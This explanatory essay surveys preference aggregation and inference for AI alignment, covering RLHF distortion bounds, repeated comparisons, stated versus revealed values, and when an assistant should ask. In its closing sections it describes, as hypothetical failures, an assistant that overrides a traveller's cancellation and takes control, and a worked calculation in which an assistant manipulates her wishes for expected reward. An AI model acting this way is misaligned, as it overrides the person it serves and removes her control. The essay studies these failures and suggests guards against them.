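In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much average utility can be lost. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of what the system chooses, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that average utility can be as little as half of what was achievable. They assume that everyone's utilities lie on a common scale from 0 to 1, and that everyone answers according to a Bradley–Terry model with the same β.

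If each person answers only one question and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

even with unlimited people. A single fitted reward has a distortion of at most D² when the system is free to choose the option with the highest score.

| β | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest possible guarantee (D) | Upper limit for a single fitted reward (D²) |
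|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25 |

The guarantee gets worse as people answer more carefully, because their mistakes then reveal less about how much they care.

The proof uses a small group with strong preferences. Suppose β is 5, and 2.47% of people value one special option at 1 and the others at 0. Everyone else values the special option at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. Every comparison then splits 50–50, so the answers don't show which option is special. Yet its average utility is 0.0247, about 2.5 times that of any other option.

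Nash learning from human feedback does achieve D. It chooses a mixture of replies that, on average, wins at least half of its comparisons against any other mixture. If one reply beats every other head to head, the method always chooses it. If the majority's preferences form a cycle, it divides its choices among several replies.

Ordinary RLHF can do much worse than D² once it includes the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose β is 5, and 97% of people value reply X at 0.2, Y at 0 and Z at 1, while the remaining 3% value Y at 1 and both X and Z at 0. Nearly all comparisons of X or Y are against Z. X wins 3.2% of its comparisons with Z and Y wins 3.6%, so Y gets a higher reward than X. If the original model almost never writes Z, the penalty keeps Z rare, and training mainly replaces X with Y. Average utility falls from about 0.19 to 0.03. Gölz and colleagues use a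 case like this to show that distortion can grow exponentially with β. Nash learning keeps its guarantee of D even with the penalty.

These worst cases don't show how much utility current systems lose. To estimate that loss, a designer would have to measure how strongly different people feel, which single anonymous answers don't reveal.

### What a second answer adds

If half of all answers favour A, everyone may be indifferent, or half may love A and half may hate it. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that anonymous binary answers, however many there are, reveal the overall direction of preference but not the source of the disagreement. Flanigan and Si found a similar ambiguity between indifference and conflict within one person.

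Asking each person the same question twice can distinguish random answers from disagreement between people. If everyone chooses between A and B at random with equal probability, a person's two answers match 50% of the time. If half the people choose A 90% of the time and the other half choose B 90% of the time, the answers match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Shirali and colleagues use linked answers like these to estimate how much preferences vary. However, people may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make the group look more divided than it is.

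Finding the option with the highest average utility can take more answers per person. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, start from the fact that a person who chooses A with probability p has log-odds of

ln(p/(1 − p)) = [p − (1 − p)] + [p² − (1 − p)²]/2 + [p³ − (1 − p)³]/3 + …

Here p² is the probability that the person chooses A twice in a row, p³ is the probability of choosing it three times in a row, and so on. The company can therefore estimate the average of each term by counting how many people choose A every time. With k answers per person, it can estimate the first k terms.

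Suppose 70% of people choose A with probability 0.70, and the other 30% choose B with probability 0.95. A gets 50.5% of the votes, but the average log-odds favour B by 0.29. In the series expansion of the average log-odds, the sum of the first three terms still slightly favours A, but adding the fourth makes it favour B.

Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of answers needed per person grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between any two options. No method can improve on this rate. One of their methods stops at a random point and used 1 to 2.24 answers per person on average in simulations, though some people had to give more. They assume that a person's repeated answers are independent and that everyone has the same known β. Existing data usually contain too few repeats. An early Chatbot Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average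 of fewer than three each.

In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove that one comparison per person is enough to find the option with the highest average utility, but not to measure how much people's utilities vary. Two comparisons per person, or one graded answer in which each person also reports whether their preference is strong, can reveal the full distribution of preferences.

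This is consistent with the other results because Ge and colleagues make stronger assumptions. In their model, utility is a weighted sum of known features, the system can ask about any combination of features, and everyone's weights have the same overall size. A customer who barely cares how tickets arrive must then care more about something else, such as price, and questions that trade one against the other will reveal this. Assuming equal size also fixes in advance how one person's utility compares with another's.

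### Choosing how to combine people

Even with better data, the designer still has to decide what the system should aim for. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists four possible targets: average utility, the utility of a subgroup, a personalised utility or some more robust combination.

**One model per person.** The travel company could avoid the problem by sending each customer tickets in the form they prefer. Systems seldom have enough answers to fit a separate model for everyone, so they typically learn a few shared components and use a handful of each person's answers to estimate their mix. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. Personalisation also can't settle decisions that apply to everyone, such as who gets a kidney.

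**Averaging** takes account of how strong people's preferences are, but needs a common unit. Shirali and colleagues describe a way to learn the average by asking one member of each group the same question and keeping only unanimous answers. Suppose a panel has three customers who prefer A by 0.1 and two who prefer B by 1, and β is 1. The log-odds of a unanimous vote for A rather than B are 3 × 0.1 − 2 × 1 = −1.7, so unanimous votes for B are about 5.5 times as common as unanimous votes for A. But only about 7% of such panels would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, methods that train the language model directly on panel votes must discard all those that aren't unanimous to learn the average correctly.

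**Voting rules.** Majority rule, Borda and Nash learning need no common unit, but a large group with a weak preference can outvote a smaller group with a strong one, as in the ticket example. The designer also has to choose a rule, and that choice can change the winner, as in the misspelt message example.

Averages can hide inequality. Halpern and colleagues compare a reply worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but the worst-off do better with the first reply, so ranking replies by their lowest utility puts it ahead. Ge and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for variation from the average, which also ranks the first reply higher.

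A rule based on the lowest utility has to compare both how well off people are and how much they gain or lose. Suppose the customers who like the app value A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, and the others value A at 0 and B at 1. The lowest utility is 0 under A and 0.5 under B, so the rule chooses B. Adding 1 to both of the second group's utilities changes none of their answers, but the lowest utility becomes 0.6 under A and 0.5 under B, so the rule chooses A. To apply the rule, the company would need other evidence about who is badly off, such as which customers have phones that can't run the app.

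## When stated and elicited values disagree, which should an AI system follow?

Even an assistant that serves only one traveller, and so doesn't have to weigh people against each other, must decide what to do when her words and choices conflict. Suppose a fast train saves an hour and costs 30 francs more than a slow one. She says saving an hour is worth 60 francs to her, but her answers to ticket queries imply 20. The assistant should book the fast train if it follows her stated value and the slow one if it follows her elicited value. Better questions may narrow the gap, but if any of it remains, the assistant needs a reason to trust one value over the other.

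### Choices, statements and reflection

Following a person's choices lets an AI system learn the trade-offs they make, including ones they can't put into words, without imposing anyone else's idea of what is good for them. But people often do things they don't want to do. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) describes a "smart" pantry that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner can't resist Doritos, so he used to keep only a few small bags at home. Because he finishes every bag, the pantry orders bigger and bigger ones, which makes him worse off even though it predicts his eating perfectly.

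Confusion, like temptation, can make people act against their own preferences. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, describe a study of court summonses for minor offences in New York City, where 47% of recipients failed to appear. When researchers redesigned the form so that the time and place were easy to find, failures to appear fell by about 15%. This suggests that at least some people had missed court because of the form, and not because they preferred to skip it, as their behaviour alone would imply.

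Her statements have the advantage of letting her disown a habit. Kleinberg et al. report an audit of Facebook's news feed, which ranks posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. The feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower in the United States, and posts by friends of another religion lower in India. Yet when researchers asked users which posts they wanted to see, they valued posts by these friends about as much as posts by other friends. The bias didn't appear in Facebook's friend suggestions, where people choose more deliberately, and time pressure seemed to increase it in a laboratory version. This suggests that the feed had learned from quick, automatic clicks that users wouldn't defend.

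But a statement can also leave out what a person would have to give up to act on it. Many people say they should save more for retirement. Ludwig and colleagues point out that for some people, the money would come from trips to see their ageing parents. A person who says "I should save more" may not have thought about this tradeoff, but her spending already reflects it.

Ludwig and colleagues therefore propose a third standard, which is what a person would choose after carefully considering all the information available at the time. They call this reflective equilibrium, a term they borrow from the philosopher John Rawls. If D is the choice she makes and D* is the one she would make on reflection, her error is

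ε = D − D*.

An economist who always trusts people's choices assumes that ε is zero, while one who nudges everyone towards saving assumes that everyone errs in the same direction. Ludwig and colleagues want algorithms that help each person find her own D*. The example they want to follow is Save More Tomorrow, a programme in which employees discussed their finances with an adviser. Of those who did, 28% raised their savings at once, 56% arranged to do so at their next pay rise and 16% chose no increase.

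Nobody can observe D* directly. Ludwig and colleagues suggest giving a random sample of people further information and advice, because those who have already reached their considered judgment should seldom change their choice. This could expose hasty decisions, but a stubborn person would also keep their choice. Reflection may also have no single end point. The traveller might come to value slow journeys after a year of reading on trains, or speed after a year of commuting by plane, and be equally well informed either way.

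### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

Knowing which of the traveller's choices were mistakes would help the assistant, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that it can't infer this from her behaviour without further assumptions. They model a person as a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions. Her behaviour in every possible situation is p(R). The assistant sees only this behaviour and has to infer both p and R.

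Suppose a website sometimes lists prices first and sometimes journey times first. The traveller buys the slow, cheap ticket when prices come first and the fast one when times come first. Several explanations fit:

| What she wants | How she turns it into choices |
|---|---|
| Speed | Chooses well when times come first, but low prices distract her when they come first |
| Money | Chooses well when prices come first, but short times distract her when they come first |
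| Nothing (every ticket scores 0) | Follows a fixed rule based on whatever comes first |
| To do exactly what she does (the ticket she buys scores 1, the other 0) | Always picks the higher score |
| To avoid what she does (the ticket she buys scores −1, the other 0) | Always picks the lower score |

Further observations can't help us choose among the five explanations, because all five predict the same choices in every situation. More generally, the behaviour we see is compatible with any reward function, because there is a possible planner that ignores the reward function and produces exactly that behaviour.

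Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the wants and the planner. Any such program also generates her choices, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that generates the choices alone. The last three explanations in the table need little more than that program. A sensible explanation must also record which choices were mistakes and how bad they were. For a real person, this would include the strength of every bias, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the absurd explanations. (Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd ones are close to the simplest possible, at least in any reasonable programming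 language. They argue, but don't prove, that the sensible ones are longer.)

Simplicity also fails to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. Let −p be a planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R),

so a traveller who wants speed and pursues it fairly well behaves just like one who hates speed and is bad at avoiding it. The second description is only two minus signs longer.

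If every reward function remains possible, whatever the system does, its loss under some reward function will be at least half the maximum possible. Suppose one ticket is worth 1 to the traveller and the other −1, and the assistant has no idea which is which. The wrong ticket leaves her 2 worse off than the right one, and the assistant can't do better than toss a coin, which has an expected loss of 1.

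Asking her doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer is also behaviour. She might say "I care about speed" because she is sincere and wants speed, or because she is insincere and wants money. We normally dismiss the second possibility because of what we already believe about people.

### Adding assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that to learn people's values, a system needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, which it can't get from observation alone. People evidently share many such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. For example, according to *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, observers assume that others act in ways likely to achieve their goals, and computer models built on this assumption closely match observers' judgments.

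The Bradley–Terry model already makes the normative assumption that people choose the better option more often than not and that their errors are random. This rules out the traveller who always picks what she likes least, but it also leaves out systematic mistakes. If the website used the two lists equally often, the model would assign the tickets equal utility for her, because it doesn't account for the order of the list.

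*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) favours a richer assumption called resource rationality, which holds that many errors come from sensible ways to save time and effort. A traveller with ten seconds to buy a ticket may reasonably look only at the first column. A system that assumes this will give more weight to choices she made after longer thought, so if she picks the fast train whenever she has five minutes, it will infer that she wants speed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say this may avoid the ambiguity, but Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas and thought them extremely difficult to apply. The assumption also can't explain everything, because the pantry's owner may think at length about the Doritos and still eat them.

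Evidence about how someone reached a decision can help too. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. If we could see whether she was reasoning from the cards or from his confidence, we could tell which she wanted. But we would have to interpret her brain signals, which requires its own assumptions.

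Kleinberg et al. study the practical side of the same difficulty. They define an inversion problem as one where the goal depends on a mental state that the data don't directly measure. They compare this to sonar. A submarine commander can use an echo's return time to work out distance only because physics relates the two, and that relationship depends on the water's temperature, pressure and salinity. Similarly, a designer needs psychology to infer preferences from clicks. The problem also arises with experts' decisions. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift, but Kleinberg et al. knew of no algorithm trained on radiologists' diagnoses that accounted for fatigue.

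Collecting more clicks improves only the prediction of clicks. Kleinberg et al. suggest asking a small sample of people what they really want, in a way that encourages them to deliberate. The designer can then learn how behaviour relates to these answers and apply the result to everyone. A survey might find, for instance, that 50-year-olds regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week, while 18-year-old athletes don't much mind. The pantry could then respond to an empty bag differently in each household. Its estimates for any one person would still be uncertain, but it would no longer have to treat everything people eat as something they are glad to have eaten.

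This method is workable, and it depends on the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say is unavoidable. The designer has decided in advance that people's deliberate answers are a better guide to their values than their snacking. Most of us would agree about Doritos, but the assumption is less obviously right for the traveller, whose deliberate answer may be the one that leaves out her budget.

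### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this search for the true preference is misguided. A preference only ranks one option above another, and people construct these rankings from reasons and values, such as honesty or health. A system that learns the ranking without the reasons may extend it to new cases in ways the person would reject. Some values may also have no common measure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may not prefer either country to the other, but may not consider them equally good. A utility function can't represent this, because it must give one option a higher number or give both the same number.

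They propose that AI systems should instead follow norms suited to their roles. A general-purpose assistant would try to meet standards for a good assistant that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on. It would admit that it may misunderstand what a user wants, and when a choice is hard, it would inform the user and leave the decision to them. It would respect the values behind a request, let those values change without manipulating them, and refuse to harm others. It would still learn each user's preferences to do its job, but maximising them would not be its goal.

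According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, developers partly do this already. The raters who train language models mostly judge whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful, so their comparisons are evidence about a standard rather than about what they want for themselves.

The proposal is less radical for simple tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single reward function where people are willing to trade their values against each other, as in travel planning. A good assistant would probably show the traveller that her words and choices conflict and let her decide. That is sensible for one booking, but it doesn't settle which ticket to buy when she can't be reached.

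Pattison (2025) defends preference-based methods in *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, drawing on a debate in political philosophy about whether we need a picture of a perfectly just society before we can make our own more just. "Non-ideal" theorists think we don't, because we can compare two policies and recognise a serious harm without such a picture. Training on comparisons works the same way, since developers repeatedly choose the better of two replies and correct the harms they find. Pattison therefore argues that the lack of fixed principles, which critics treat as a defect, is a strength when people disagree about values.

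This is a good answer to anyone who wants a complete theory of value first. It is less convincing to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who also want standards that people negotiate and revise. Improvement by comparison also depends on people noticing harms when they compare. Raters who reward flattery make a system worse at each step, and developers need some standard other than the raters' approval to recognise this. On the other hand, people who negotiate role norms will draw on their own preferences.

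### Letting people edit what the model inferred

Another option is to show people what a model has inferred about them and let them correct it. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) tested this with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films.

A language model first listed reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condensed these reasons into ten named dimensions, such as privacy or tradition for the dilemmas and emotional depth or humour for the films. The researchers located each dimension within the 4,096 numbers that represented an option. A preference model could then learn one weight for each of the ten dimensions instead of thousands of unnamed weights.

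Each participant made 20 binary choices, and one group did nothing else. After each choice, a second group saw three inferences in plain words and could affirm or remove each one. A third group could change the strength of an inference, on a scale from "skip" to "love" in the film study. Wojtowicz and colleagues separately measured whether the method predicted people's choices better and whether people endorsed the results.

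| | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Preference for its profile of them | Higher rating for its prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Moral dilemmas** | | | |
| Named dimensions, no editing | +8.1 | not tested | +1.46 |
| Affirm or remove | +4.5 | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Change strength | +2.3 | +0.64 | +0.81 |
| **Films** | | | |
| Named dimensions, no editing | +6.8 | not tested | +2.17 |
| Affirm or remove | −0.7 | +1.07 | +0.70 |
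| Change strength | +2.6 | +1.37 | +0.52 |

The rows without editing compare the named dimensions with ten random ones. The other rows compare the edited model with an unedited model that used the same named dimensions, so they show only the effect of editing. Every difference except −0.7 was statistically significant.

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the named dimensions. Editing usually added a little more and helped most when the model had seen few choices. But people who affirmed or removed inferences about films clearly preferred the edited profile, even though it predicted their choices no better. They may have liked it because it reflected what they had just said. The comparison is also imperfect because the researchers measured accuracy on retuned models, while participants had judged the earlier versions.

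Predictive accuracy is not the right test of every correction. Suppose the traveller sees "You care more about price than speed" and removes it because she wants to stop being so stingy. If she keeps buying cheap tickets, her edit will make the model's predictions worse, though it may describe how she wants the assistant to act. A designer who accepts only edits that improve prediction has already decided that the assistant should follow her choices rather than what she says she wants.

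### Staying uncertain and asking

The assistant can give each account of her values some probability instead of picking one, then ask her or leave the decision to her when a mistake would be serious. The fast train is better by 30 francs if an hour is worth 60 francs to her, but the slow train is better by 10 francs if an hour is worth 20. An assistant that considers these equally likely should book the fast train, with a one-in-two chance of losing her 10 francs. The value of information is therefore up to 5 francs, and the assistant should ask if avoiding the interruption is worth less than that to her. If the stakes were ten times higher, asking would be worth up to 50 francs.

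This works only if the truth is among the possibilities the assistant considers. Suppose the traveller would pay 60 francs to save an hour but, as in the earlier example, avoids fast trains because they are too crowded. An assistant that doesn't consider crowding assumes that someone who values an hour at 60 francs would buy the slow ticket 20% of the time, and someone who values it at 20 francs would do so 60% of the time. Each slow ticket triples the odds in favour of the lower figure, so after five the odds are 243 to 1. The assistant then estimates that asking is worth only 30/244, or about 0.12 francs, so it stops asking. When the railway introduces reserved seats on the fast train, the assistant keeps booking the slow one.

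The assistant was uncertain at first, but became falsely confident because its model was wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work by Milli and colleagues on how a wrong model of someone's reward function can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence. One safeguard is to ask occasionally even when the answer seems obvious. *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* suggests another, which is to trust an inferred quantity only if it predicts well in a wide variety of situations. A few choices between trains with free seats would have exposed the assistant's mistake.

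Deference can also fail when the assistant believes the traveller is irrational. Milli and colleagues argued that a robot that serves people well shouldn't blindly obey their mistaken orders. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the "darker side" of this argument: if the traveller's decisions fall short of what she wants, a system that maximises her inferred reward can do better by taking control. For example, when she cancels a booking, the assistant may treat the cancellation as another error.

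Uncertainty also doesn't remove the assistant's incentive, described earlier, to change what she wants. Suppose the best possible result under her present values scores 10, and the assistant assigns a 1% probability to the theory that whatever it manipulates her into wanting is what she truly wants. If it can create a craving that scores 1,000 when satisfied but lowers the score under her present values to 9, manipulation has an expected score of 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 9 = 18.91. This is higher than 10, so the assistant would manipulate her despite being 99% sure that this was wrong.

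More careful estimates of her utility may not prevent this, because even a small probability of a large reward can lead to the same result. A fixed rule could prevent it, such as one that forbids the assistant to override an explicit refusal or to try to change her wishes to make them easier to satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend norms of this kind for assistants. The drawback is that the assistant must sometimes let her make a mistake it could have prevented, such as refusing a ticket to a court hearing because she misread the summons.
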